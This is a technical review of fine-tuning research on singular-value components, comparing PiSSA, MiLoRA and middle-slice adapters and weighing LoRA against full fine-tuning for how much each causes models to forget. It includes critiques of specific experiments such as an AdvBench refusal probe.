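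Staats and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning refines a model mainly through its weak components. A simpler explanation is that a model can use fine-tuning to make up for components removed beforehand, but not for those removed afterwards. This result could have occurred even if the weakest tenth had been equally important to BERT all along. The Pythia experiment also supports this explanation, because the weakest tenth of the components in its feed-forward matrices mattered without any task fine-tuning.

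The weakest tenth may also contain different directions after fine-tuning, because singular vectors change easily when their singular values are close together. If deleting it after fine-tuning removed part of what the model had just learned, accuracy on the new task would fall. That drop would show where the update ended up in the new matrix, but very little about what the old weak components contained.

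The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* makes a more modest claim in its abstract, that the smallest tenth of singular values "can be" the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning. A smaller project, *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, deleted singular values from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on several GLUE tasks. The smallest values were critical early in fine-tuning and became less so with longer training. This is weak evidence because it comes from a short account on a personal project page, but it suggests that the BERT result could depend on when training stops.

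The earlier version by Staats and colleagues also warned that removing small singular values from an aligned model could destroy its alignment. None of the experiments described above tested this. BoolQ measures question answering, and neither BERT nor Pythia-410M is a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. The final version's abstract omits the warning, but *SMoA* later cited the study as showing that deletion can raise perplexity "especially after alignment or downstream fine-tuning". In the earlier version, the perplexity results came from Pythia without task fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning results were BERT accuracies.

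### Sharpening and smoothing instead of deleting

Setting a singular value to zero is drastic. Luan and colleagues made gentler changes and worked with current chat models. They kept all the singular directions and only moved the singular values further apart or closer together. If g is the geometric mean of a matrix's singular values, each value σᵢ becomes

σᵢ′ = g × (σᵢ / g)^(1+α)

A positive α sharpens the spectrum by making strong components stronger and weak ones weaker, while a negative α smooths it. For diag(10, 1, 0.1), the geometric mean is 1, so α = −0.15 gives roughly diag(7.08, 1, 0.14), and α = +0.15 gives diag(14.1, 1, 0.07).

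Luan and colleagues applied this to every up- and down-projection in five models, without training the models afterwards. The five were Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, Qwen3 at 8 billion, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward "experts". The researchers tested nine values of α from −0.2 to +0.2 on 118 subtasks from MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux, which test academic and professional knowledge; AGIEval, which draws on real exams; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

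Among the separate tests run in full, the largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The models were told to answer directly, without reasoning steps. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.324 to 0.551 at α = −0.15, which strengthens weak components relative to strong ones.

The same model did worse on all four of the larger collections at that setting:

| Llama-3.1-8B, mean score | α = −0.2 | α = −0.15 | Unchanged | α = +0.2 |
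|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.167 | 0.321 | 0.447 | 0.288 |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.353 | 0.412 | 0.498 | 0.475 |
| AGIEval | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.419 | 0.351 |
| BBH | 0.386 | 0.442 | 0.451 | 0.352 |

Smoothing did not help this model with mathematics in general either. On MATH, a set of harder problems, its best direct-answer score came from sharpening at α = +0.10, which gained only 1.6 points. When Luan and colleagues let it reason step by step on MATH, no setting beat the unchanged model.

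Luan and colleagues checked whether the GSM8K gain came from better formatting. The rate of format errors was 0.000 before and after, while the rate of wrong answers fell from 0.676 to 0.449. This rules out formatting as the explanation, but the check is lenient because almost any response containing a number would pass. The scoring program looked for a boxed answer and, if it found none, used fallback rules such as taking the last number in the response.

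The check also cannot detect whether a model has stopped following the instruction to skip its reasoning. The models had up to 256 tokens for each answer, enough to work through many school problems. If smoothing made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to write out its steps, accuracy would rise with no format errors because the model was following instructions less closely. Comparing response lengths would give strong evidence of whether this happened.

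Answer format may explain some of the other large gains too. On a BBH task about the order of events, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.024 with its original weights and 0.524 after smoothing. Guessing among the task's four options should score about 0.25, so a capable model that scores 0.024 is probably giving its answers in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. The same model scored 0.345 on MMLU-Redux, where the smaller Qwen3 8B scored 0.661, although it beat Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro. Its improvement to 0.412 on MMLU-Redux after sharpening is therefore weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

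Mean scores over whole collections barely improved. In 15 of the 20 pairings of five models with four collections, no setting raised the mean by even one percentage point. Losses could be far bigger, especially in the smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.345 to 0.137 on MMLU-Pro at α = −0.2, while Qwen3-30B-A3B fell only from 0.690 to 0.659.

Luan and colleagues conclude that strong sharpening harms language and deductive skills more reliably than smoothing does. This fits Qwen3 8B well, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse with smoothing (α = −0.2) than with sharpening (α = +0.2) on three of the four collections. The division into skills is also questionable, because another language model was used to rate how much each subtask draws on factual knowledge, language understanding and deduction. A fit based on those three skills explained only about 26% of the variation in score changes across all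 subtasks, though it explained 82% for MMLU-Pro alone.

The results also do not isolate the effect of the balance between strong and weak components, because keeping the geometric mean of the singular values fixed does not fix the overall size of the matrix. In the toy matrix, α = −0.15 cuts the squared Frobenius norm from about 101 to 51, and α = +0.15 doubles it to about 200. Smoothing shrinks this norm and sharpening enlarges it unless all the singular values are equal. Some of the changes in score could therefore come from feed-forward layers having weaker or stronger output. A useful comparison would be to multiply the whole matrix by a constant that gives the same norm. The same α also has more effect in layers where the singular values are already far apart, as Luan and colleagues point out.

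Luan and colleagues call their safety probe exploratory, and it is weaker evidence than the rest. They gave each model the first 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, limited responses to 150 tokens and had a language model score each one from 0 to 3 for refusal. For this probe they varied α from −0.3 to +0.3, beyond the values at which some models had already lost most of their MMLU-Pro score. A model too damaged to give useful instructions might look safer on this test. They report the best setting for each model, so an engineer can learn little about how easily refusals break down. AdvBench also has no harmless requests, so the probe can't detect a model that refuses everything.

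### Why deletion cannot predict forgetting

Deleting a component shows how much the model uses it. Fine-tuning changes the component differently and can disturb the old outputs far more or far less than deletion would. In the earlier example with W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and C = diag(100, 1, 0.001), lowering the largest singular value from 10 to 9.9 disturbed the old outputs by 1, while deleting that component would disturb them by 10² × 100 = 10,000.

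For the third component, deletion instead understates the damage training can do. Deleting it does damage of 0.1² × 0.001 = 0.00001, because its singular value can fall only from 0.1 to zero. Training has no such limit, and the earlier increase to 2.1 did 400 times as much damage. A harmless deletion therefore does not show that a component is safe to train. The same limitation applies to the component-by-component deletion curve of Quercia and colleagues.

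Deleting singular components also leaves the others unchanged, whereas a trained adapter can change the weights along directions that were meant to stay frozen. A network can also compensate for deleted components during training, as BERT may have done when the smallest tenth of its components was removed before it was fine-tuned on BoolQ. Researchers therefore have to train components and measure what the model forgets to learn which ones are safe to train.

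## Experiments that train only the largest, smallest or middle components

### PiSSA's results on new tasks

Meng and colleagues proposed PiSSA as a way to learn faster, and their main experiments measure learning. They claim that it converges faster, reaches higher accuracy on the new task and reduces rounding error when the frozen residual is stored in 4 bits. None of these claims is about the model's old abilities.

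The PiSSA paper fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters on 100,000 examples of mathematics, programming or conversation, then tested each model on the same skill. LLaMA 2 7B reached 53.07% on the GSM8K school mathematics problems with PiSSA, against 42.30% with LoRA and 49.05% with full fine-tuning. On GLUE, where the test also matched the training data, two smaller models did better with PiSSA than with LoRA in 14 of 16 comparisons.

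Meng and colleagues trained a small network to recognise odd handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on even ones to show that PiSSA reaches a lower loss on the new digits in the same number of steps. They did not retest the network on the odd digits, which would have shown how much of the first task it had forgotten.

### MiLoRA's measurements of forgetting

Wang and colleagues measured forgetting by fine-tuning LLaMA 2 7B on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 problems built from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. They then computed the forgetting loss on WikiText-103, which rises as the fine-tuned model's predictions diverge from the original model's. The loss was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA, so most of the difference is between PiSSA and the other two methods. These figures come from one model, one training set and one configuration, and Wang and colleagues don't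 report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

A measurement from the query matrix of the 16th layer suggests that larger weight changes alone don't explain PiSSA's high loss. Wang and colleagues took the 64 strongest directions of each method's update and found a norm of 68.2 for LoRA, 55.8 for PiSSA and 45.0 for MiLoRA. These directions make up LoRA's whole update, but PiSSA's update can have twice the rank, so its full norm could be as high as 78.9, which is only 16% larger than LoRA's.

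The updates differed far more in direction. Along the directions that PiSSA's update used most, the pretrained matrix had a norm of 17.6, compared with 1.9 for MiLoRA's, 1.8 for LoRA's and 1.5 for random directions. PiSSA had changed the layer in directions where the pretrained matrix was strong, while the other two had mostly changed it in other directions. This is fairly good evidence that an update's direction matters as well as its size, although Wang and colleagues give the numbers for only two matrices from one layer. The second, a feed-forward matrix, showed a similar trend.

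In another experiment they kept the method the same and changed only which components started the adapter:

| Adapter starts from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60.7% | 14.6% |
| A random sample of components | 63.2% | 15.5% |
| Minor components | 64.0% | 16.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adapting the minor components is important, but their result with a random start mainly supports avoiding the strongest components. If the random sample held 64 of 4,096 components, it would include on average only one of the strongest 64 and one of the weakest 64, so nearly all of it would come from the middle. Starting from this sample instead of the principal components raised the GSM8K score by 2.5 points. Starting from the weakest components raised it by another 0.8 points, or about 11 of the 1,319 questions. That is less than the standard error, which is about 1.3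 points for a score near 63% on a test of that length, so it is weak evidence that the weakest components are better than the middle ones. The experiment also measures only the new task, so it cannot show which start causes the least forgetting.

### How the training settings reverse the ranking

Using the same model and the same kind of problems, Meng and colleagues found PiSSA ahead, while Wang and colleagues found MiLoRA ahead. Wang and colleagues suspected that training settings explained the difference. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 100,000 MetaMathQA examples at rank 128, once with PiSSA's settings and once with their own, which they had taken from an earlier project, LLM-Adapters.

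| Average of GSM8K and MATH | PiSSA's settings | MiLoRA's settings |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 33.7 |
| PiSSA | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| MiLoRA | 22.6 | 35.1 |

Each method wins under the settings its inventors chose. The scores in the left-hand column also confirm Meng and colleagues' original result. PiSSA scored 51.3% on GSM8K and LoRA 41.5%, both within two points of the scores they reported.

PiSSA uses a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples. MiLoRA, according to Quercia and colleagues, uses a learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of 16. One pass through 100,000 examples therefore takes about 780 steps with PiSSA's settings and 6,250 with MiLoRA's. Because MiLoRA's learning rate is 15 times as high and it takes eight times as many steps, Adam could move a weight roughly 120 times as far as it would with PiSSA's settings.

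That extra distance made almost no difference to PiSSA, whose GSM8K score was 51.3% both times. LoRA's average rose by 10.1 points and MiLoRA's by 12.5, because neither had learned enough at the low learning rate. PiSSA had, since its large starting factors let it change the matrix faster at any given rate, as the first-step derivation showed.

Wang and colleagues consider the right-hand column the fair comparison because every method scored higher there. But they did not tune any method's settings, and a learning rate that suits LoRA and MiLoRA may be too high for PiSSA. In the tuned comparison by Lee and colleagues, PiSSA and LoRA scored nearly the same, but needed learning rates that differed by a factor of ten.

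The learning rate matters for forgetting too. The losses of 2.54 and 6.07 both come from MiLoRA's settings, under which PiSSA makes large changes that bring it little extra accuracy. They show that PiSSA forgets more at that learning rate, but not how much it forgets at a rate that suits it.

### Sliding the slice from one end to the other

Quercia and colleagues tested slices at several positions between the largest and smallest components. The "start" of a slice is the number of stronger components before it, so PiSSA's start is 0.

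Most of the experiments use ViT-B, an image transformer pretrained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and fine-tune it on eleven other datasets of everyday objects, textures, food, pets, flowers, dogs, cars and aircraft. Each weight matrix has 768 singular components and each slice holds 32 of them, so MiLoRA's slice, the 32 smallest, starts at 736. Forgetting here means the drop in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

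Over all eleven collections, the average fall was 6.45 points for PiSSA and 2.69, 2.57 and 2.82 points for slices starting at 128, 256 and 512. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same, averaging 89.08% for PiSSA and between 89.17% and 89.39% for slices starting at 32 to 256.

The full curve, averaged over nine of the collections (all except dogs and aircraft), has the shape of a lopsided U. The same nine collections also allow a comparison with much smaller slices:

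| Start of the slice | Fall in ImageNet accuracy, rank 32 | Fall in ImageNet accuracy, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PiSSA) | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 32 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 128 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 512 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 736 (MiLoRA at rank 32) | 3.9 | 3.1 |

At rank 32, PiSSA costs 4.3 points more than the best slice and MiLoRA only 1.1 more. Skipping the 32 strongest components and training the next 32 already removes most of PiSSA's disadvantage. MiLoRA forgot less than PiSSA on every one of the nine collections, so the part of its case that concerns the principal components holds up well. It forgot more than the slice at 256 on eight of the nine. (The exception was pets, where they were almost level.)

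On this image model, LoRA lost an average of 8.79 points over the eleven collections, more than PiSSA. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on the language model LLaMA 2, where PiSSA lost more than LoRA.

### Training length and other checks

The U-shaped pattern appears only after the model has trained long enough to fit the new images well, and it deepens with further training. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, accuracy on the new task levels off at about the same value whichever slice is trained, but training the largest or smallest components keeps reducing ImageNet accuracy faster than training the middle ones.

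The same effect makes the averages harder to interpret. Quercia and colleagues report the "maximum mean" of four runs over up to 200 passes through the data. If they took each method's figures from the pass with its best average accuracy, the methods trained for different lengths of time, which accounts for some of the differences in forgetting. This seems to have happened with slices of 64 components on Food-101, where ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.12 points at start 128 but 3.53 at start 256, slightly more than PiSSA's 3.34. A different stopping point would explain this jump more easily than a property of the components.

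Weight decay may also have hurt PiSSA on the larger datasets, because it shrinks the strongest part of the pretrained matrix. Quercia and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of ten. At that batch size, 200 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take a million steps. If the learning rate stayed constant, decay alone would shrink BA by about a third, unless gradients from the training loss counteracted it. In MiLoRA, decay would remove the same fraction from a much weaker part of the matrix. This could add to the left arm of the U even without interference between old and new knowledge. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would show how much it matters.

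Checks at other ranks support the general U shape. At rank 8, the least forgetting comes from slices that start between 32 and 128, closer to the top than at rank 32. A start of 32 is only 4% of the way down the list, outside the 16% to 66% range that Quercia and colleagues recommend. CIFAR-100 does not follow the U shape at rank 8. The slice starting at 736 lost 2.62 points, compared with 3.06 for the slice at 256 and 3.47 for the slice at 512.

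The label "MiLoRA" is also a problem in these checks, because Quercia and colleagues attach it to start 736 at every rank, although the correct start depends on the rank. At rank 8, the weakest slice would start at 760, so a slice starting at 736 leaves out the 24 weakest components. At rank 64, the weakest slice would start at 704, and one starting at 736 would extend past the last component. Either the label or the slice is wrong, so the rank checks test MiLoRA less exactly than PiSSA.

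They repeated the image experiments on DINOv2, a larger vision transformer with matrices 1,024 wide. They again report a U-shaped curve, with the best balance at intermediate starts.

### Why frozen components change

Quercia and colleagues tested whether the strongest components matter most to old abilities by deleting one component at a time from the pretrained model and measuring the loss of ImageNet accuracy. The loss declined steadily from the strongest component to the weakest. This would suggest that forgetting should also fall steadily as the trained slice moves toward the weakest components, but forgetting follows a U shape, and deletion doesn't predict the rise on the right side.

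To find the cause of the right arm, they looked at the trained weights in the coordinates of the original SVD. Let U₀ and V₀ hold the output and input directions of the pretrained matrix, and let W′ be the matrix after fine-tuning. They compute

M = U₀ᵀW′V₀

Before training, M is the diagonal matrix of singular values. After training, a changed diagonal entry means that an original component has become stronger or weaker. A nonzero off-diagonal entry means that an input direction now also contributes to the output direction of a different component, which Quercia and colleagues describe as a rotation. In the earlier example of a leak, the 0.09 in the corner was a change in a frozen component's diagonal entry, and the two entries of 0.095 were off the diagonal.

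In models fine-tuned on Caltech-101, the components in the trained slice changed most, as expected, but frozen components changed too. PiSSA and MiLoRA both changed the very largest components more than training an intermediate slice did. This is unsurprising for PiSSA, which trains those components. MiLoRA's adapter started from the smallest components, yet it altered the largest ones, which freezing was meant to protect.

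Quercia and colleagues then weighted each component's change by the damage caused by deleting it, and added up the results. The weighted diagonal changes formed a shallow U across the possible starts. The U was deeper in their comparison of layer outputs, both on and off the diagonal. This fits the idea that the activation covariance affects how much a weight change matters. But the evidence for this mechanism is limited, because the analysis covers one collection, with a single trained model per slice, and deletion damage is an imperfect guide to training damage.

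It also doesn't explain why MiLoRA should leak into the strongest components more than a middle slice does. The first-step formula predicts the opposite, because the size of an early leak depends on the singular values in the slice, and MiLoRA's are the smallest. Scale may still be the reason, but later in training. Small starting factors make the early changes small, so the factors may have to move further before the model fits the new task, and they leak more into the frozen directions as they move, as in the worked example. Quercia and colleagues did not test this. An experiment could separate the effect of a slice's position from that of its scale by giving every slice the same starting singular values and adjusting the frozen part to keep the model unchanged at the start.

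In *SDC-LoRA*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues provide independent evidence for drift. They observed that updates starting among the minor components shift progressively towards the principal ones during fine-tuning, which agrees with the right arm of the U and its growth over time. Wang and colleagues, however, found that MiLoRA's finished updates still lay closer to the weakest directions than to the strongest. Both can be true, because even a small part of an update can do a lot of damage if it lies along directions that the old inputs use heavily.

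### The same experiment on a language model

Quercia and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on mathematics, Python programming and common-sense questions. Its matrices have 4,096 components or more in each direction, and the slices held 128 of them, starting at 0, 1024, 2048, 3072 or 3968. They used three training setups:

- PiSSA's own, with a learning rate of 0.00002
- an "extended" version of it, with the rate raised to 0.00035, 0.0003 or 0.0001
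- MiLoRA's own, with a rate of 0.0003, rank 64, batches of 16 and adapters on fewer matrices

They describe the extended rate as the highest stable one. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task in percent, then the forgetting loss.

| Slice and setup | Mathematics | Python | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA, own setup | 39.5 / 3.26 | 34.3 / 3.19 | 84.2 / 3.24 |
| PiSSA, extended | 21.3 / 7.23 | 37.9 / 4.71 | 82.4 / 3.64 |
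| Start 1024, extended | 42.8 / 3.84 | 41.7 / 3.63 | 84.6 / 3.17 |
| Start 2048, extended | 42.5 / 3.64 | 42.4 / 3.70 | 84.5 / 3.14 |
| Start 3072, extended | 43.0 / 3.61 | 41.2 / 3.44 | 84.4 / 3.14 |
| MiLoRA, extended | 32.0 / 5.00 | 29.7 / 5.25 | 84.3 / 3.21 |
| MiLoRA, own setup | 40.2 / 4.27 | 39.4 / 3.59 | 74.6 / 10.68 |

In the extended rows, training the middle slices gives the least forgetting and the highest accuracy, and both measures worsen toward either end. The averages may overstate this advantage because they include some runs at the ends that had exploding gradients, meaning that the updates grew out of control and wrecked the model.

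The spread between MiLoRA's runs suggests that one in four failed. Its accuracy on mathematics averaged 32.03 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 21.36. Three runs at 42.7 and one at zero would give a mean of 32.03 and a standard deviation of 21.35. The Python results, with a mean of 29.71 and a standard deviation of 19.83, fit three runs near 39.6 and one at zero just as closely.

The same reasoning applies to the forgetting losses. If three runs were alike and one failed, MiLoRA's mean loss of 5.00 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 2.73, implies a loss of about 3.6 for each of the three good runs and 9.1 for the failed one. On Python, the same calculation also gives about 3.6 for the good runs. Training the middle slices gave losses between 3.44 and 3.84 on these two tasks, so MiLoRA seems to have caused no more forgetting than that when its training did not fail. On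 common sense, where no run failed, the loss was 3.21 for MiLoRA and 3.14 to 3.17 for the middle slices.

On LLaMA 2, then, the right arm of the U comes almost entirely from one failed run on each of two tasks. The evidence for PiSSA's arm is stronger, because all its Python runs learned the task and their forgetting loss still averaged 4.71, about one unit above the middle slices. On mathematics, PiSSA's averages are consistent with two of its four runs failing, which would leave the other two at a loss of about 4.6.

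A failure rate of one in four is a drawback, and the middle slices had no such trouble at these learning rates. But the failures reflect training stability, and a lower learning rate may prevent them. The extended learning rate was evidently the highest stable one for the middle slices and too high for the largest and smallest, so the comparison favoured the middle slices.

### Forgetting at a method's own learning rate

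Training the largest components can cause less forgetting than training the middle ones if the learning rate is low enough, a possibility that Wang and colleagues' experiment left open. At its own low learning rate, PiSSA had a forgetting loss of 3.26 on mathematics, compared with 7.23 at the higher rate and 3.61 to 3.84 for the middle slices. On Python, its loss was 3.19, compared with 3.44 to 3.70 for the middle slices.

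It also teaches the model less. Training the middle slices gave scores about three points higher on mathematics and seven to eight points higher on Python, but caused more forgetting. On common sense, however, the middle slices gave both slightly higher accuracy and slightly less forgetting.

MiLoRA depends on its settings at least as much. On common sense, its forgetting loss was 3.21 in the extended setup and 10.68 in MiLoRA's own setup, where its accuracy also dropped by nearly ten points. MiLoRA's own setup used three times the learning rate and, because its batches were smaller, eight times as many steps. Within the extended setup, changing which components were trained moved the common-sense forgetting loss by at most 0.5.

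Forgetting losses from different teams are hard to compare. For MiLoRA on mathematics in its own setup, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 40.7% and a forgetting loss of 2.54, while Quercia and colleagues report 40.2% and 4.27. The teams may have computed the loss differently, or their models may have forgotten different amounts despite learning about equally well.

### What is left of the three recommendations

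PiSSA recommends training the principal components. This does speed up training at low learning rates, which is what Meng and colleagues set out to show, but there is little evidence that it limits forgetting. Although a low learning rate reduces forgetting, training the principal components lost more ImageNet accuracy in the image experiments than training any other slice for the same new-task accuracy.

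MiLoRA advises freezing the strongest components and training the weakest. Both teams found that freezing the strongest components seems to reduce forgetting compared with training them at the same rate. It is much less certain that the weakest components are the best ones to train. Training a random sample of components did almost as well on GSM8K, and on images, training the middle slices kept about one more point of ImageNet accuracy.

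The case for training only the middle components is strongest on images, where models forgot less and learned equally well. On LLaMA 2, the clearest advantage is that training these components tolerates higher learning rates, which lead to higher accuracy.

The evidence for the U-shaped curve still comes from the experiments of Quercia and colleagues. *SDC-LoRA* supports one part of their explanation, the drift of minor-component updates, but does not repeat the sliding-slice experiment. The overlap measurements in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* tend instead to support training the smallest components, as MiLoRA does.

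A convincing replication would train every slice at a range of learning rates, with several runs at each, count failed runs separately, and compare forgetting between models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task. Without such a replication, an engineer who switches from PiSSA or MiLoRA to a middle slice on a language model can expect steadier training at high learning rates, but cannot yet count on less forgetting when each method is trained at its best learning rate.

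## Whether low-rank adapters forget less than full fine-tuning

PiSSA and MiLoRA freeze part of each pretrained matrix, while ordinary LoRA freezes all of it. If frozen weights protect old knowledge, a model trained with LoRA should forget less than one trained with full fine-tuning, which freezes nothing. LoRA models often do forget less, but they often learn less of the new task too, so they may forget less because training changed them less.

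### Llama 2 on code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics in two ways. The first was continued pretraining on raw text, using up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. The second was instruction fine-tuning on questions with answers, with up to 16 passes through either 73 million tokens of programming problems or the 103 million tokens of MetaMathQA.

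"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. It measures the new skills with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. It measures the old abilities by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and the harder set of ARC science questions.

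After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 26.3% on HumanEval and 54.5% on tests of its old abilities. LoRA scored 22.4% and 61.7% at rank 256, and 16.2% and 63.5% at rank 16. Lowering the rank preserved more of the old abilities but reduced what the model learned about code.

### Comparing models that have learned equally well

The models behind those figures had learned different amounts. The rank-16 model retained the most, but its HumanEval score had risen by only two points since the first checkpoint.

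Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, define a tradeoff that deals with this problem. Fine-tune one pretrained model under many different settings, and let each resulting model θ′ contribute a point with two coordinates:

( L_old(θ′), L_new(θ′) )

L_old is the loss on the pretraining data, and L_new is the loss on the new task. The best models lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other model in the set has a lower loss on one task without a higher loss on the other. A method has an advantage if it reaches a lower L_old at the same L_new. With only a few models, a researcher can compare old-task results between models with the same new-task result.

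Biderman and colleagues plotted similar curves using benchmark scores. Their tables contain several pairs of models with close new-task scores. Each cell below lists the new-task score, then the average score on the old abilities, both in percent.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | Difference in old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 21.8 / 59.9 (4 billion tokens) | 22.4 / 61.7 (20 billion) | LoRA ahead by 1.8 |
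| Mathematical web pages | 22.4 / 62.9 (4 billion tokens) | 20.3 / 62.0 (16 billion) | Full ahead by 0.9 |
| Programming instructions | 49.7 / 44.6 (8 passes) | 49.8 / 63.1 (4 passes) | LoRA ahead by 18.5 |
| MetaMathQA | 60.4 / 59.8 (1 pass) | 60.7 / 60.7 (2 passes) | LoRA ahead by 0.9 |
| Mixed chat data (GSM8K score) | 32.4 / 66.0 (2 passes) | 33.5 / 64.9 (4 passes) | Full ahead by 1.1 |

At the end of training on Python code, LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning in retaining earlier abilities was 7.2 points, but it was only 1.8 points when the two were compared at nearly equal HumanEval scores. Most of the lead therefore came from LoRA learning less. LoRA also needed five times as much data as full fine-tuning to reach a similar HumanEval score.

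When trained on mathematical web pages, LoRA forgot no less than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning had reached 29.3% on GSM8K and LoRA 20.2%, yet their averages on the old abilities were nearly equal, at 61.8% and 61.6% respectively. Biderman and colleagues note that these pages consist largely of ordinary English sentences. Training on them may have kept the old abilities in use.

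LoRA had a large advantage over full fine-tuning when trained on programming instructions, whichever pair of models is compared. After a single pass over the data, full fine-tuning had already lowered the score on old abilities to 59.5%, below LoRA's score at its best HumanEval result. On MetaMathQA, the curves for the two methods cross. LoRA did slightly better at the scores in the table, but full fine-tuning reached 64.1% on GSM8K with 59.9% on the old abilities, while LoRA at rank 256 reached 62.5% on GSM8K with the same 59.9% after four passes.

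The mixed chat data, Tülu-v2-mix, is closer to what people commonly use LoRA for. Full fine-tuning did best after two passes and then deteriorated, while LoRA did best after four. By the sixth pass, full fine-tuning had fallen to 62.1% on the old abilities, and the LoRA models scored between 62.9% and 65.7%. Comparing the models after six passes therefore suggests that LoRA protects old knowledge, but comparing each model at its best shows little difference, or a small one in favour of full fine-tuning.

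Biderman and colleagues trained one model per condition, so gaps of about a point could be noise. Their curves vary only the rank and the length of training. They chose learning rates by new-task score, and on programming instructions full fine-tuning reached at least 90% of its best score at two other rates. If either rate was lower than the chosen one, it could have caused much less forgetting with nearly the same score. LoRA's 18.5-point advantage therefore comes from comparing one LoRA recipe with one full fine-tuning recipe, and a wider search over learning rates might narrow it.

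### How forgetting grows with parameters and steps

Kalajdzievski measured how forgetting grows during LoRA training itself. He trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B at six ranks from 8 to 256, for 260 steps of 32 examples each, and computed the forgetting loss on WikiText-103. On OpenOrca, the collection of instructions, the results lay close to a straight line:

forgetting loss ≈ 2.05 − 1.73 × new-task loss

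On OpenOrca, forgetting rose by about 0.17 for every 0.1 fall in the new-task loss. On news articles, it rose by about 0.11. With all ranks pooled, a linear fit explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 97.4% on news. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters avoids forgetting for a given level of new-task performance.

He also fitted forgetting to the number of trainable parameters, P, and the number of steps, N:

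forgetting loss = s − c × [ (a/P)^α + (b/N)^β ]^ρ

The other letters are constants he estimated from the data. As P or N grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards a ceiling, s. With his OpenOrca constants, the formula gives a larger effect for training steps than for trainable parameters within his range. At rank 8, going from step 50 to step 260 raises the forgetting loss from about 0.71 to 0.87. At step 260, going from rank 8 to rank 256 multiplies the trainable parameters by 32 but raises the loss only to about 0.92. An engineer who cuts the rank and then trains for longer could easily end up with more forgetting.

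Kalajdzievski then tried methods outside this range. LoRA at rank 2,500 has 6.2 billion trainable parameters, compared with 6.5 billion for full fine-tuning. It learned and forgot very similar amounts to full fine-tuning, even though its entire pretrained matrix was frozen. This is fairly direct evidence that freezing the matrix does not by itself protect the model from forgetting.

Two of the other methods forgot more than the straight line predicted from their new-task loss. One trained only the top three layers, and the other, IA3, trains about 1.1 million scaling factors. The line explained only about 19% of the variation among these extra runs, against 87% for the formula with P and N. So methods can forget different amounts for the same amount of learning, and freezing most of a network's layers can increase that forgetting. It is less clear whether the formula holds for full fine-tuning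 in general, since he tested it on one dataset. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* covers full fine-tuning but leaves adapters to future work.

### When LoRA learns as much

If LoRA learned exactly as much as full fine-tuning, any remaining difference in forgetting could not be explained by LoRA learning less. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that high-rank LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in about the same number of steps on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, ranks from 1 to 512, and a separate search for the best learning rate in each condition.

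The adapters had to cover the feed-forward matrices, because adapters on attention alone learned less even with the same number of trainable parameters. They also needed enough capacity for the data. Thinking Machines estimates that a dataset contains at most about one bit of information per token and that a network can store about two bits per parameter.

At rank 256, LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million trainable parameters, enough to store about 1.3 billion bits. That is far too little for 20 billion tokens of code, but ample for 73 million tokens of programming instructions. This matches Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining but kept up on instructions. Capacity is only an approximate guide, though. Rank 64 should also have had enough room for the instructions, yet after four passes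 over them it scored 41.7% on HumanEval, against 47.0% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, a ratio that held across 14 Llama and Qwen models. Using the same learning rate for both methods will therefore usually leave the LoRA model undertrained, and an undertrained model looks well protected against forgetting. For continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues list the same rate, 0.00001, for both methods. That choice may explain some of LoRA's shortfall on HumanEval and some of the retention that came with it.

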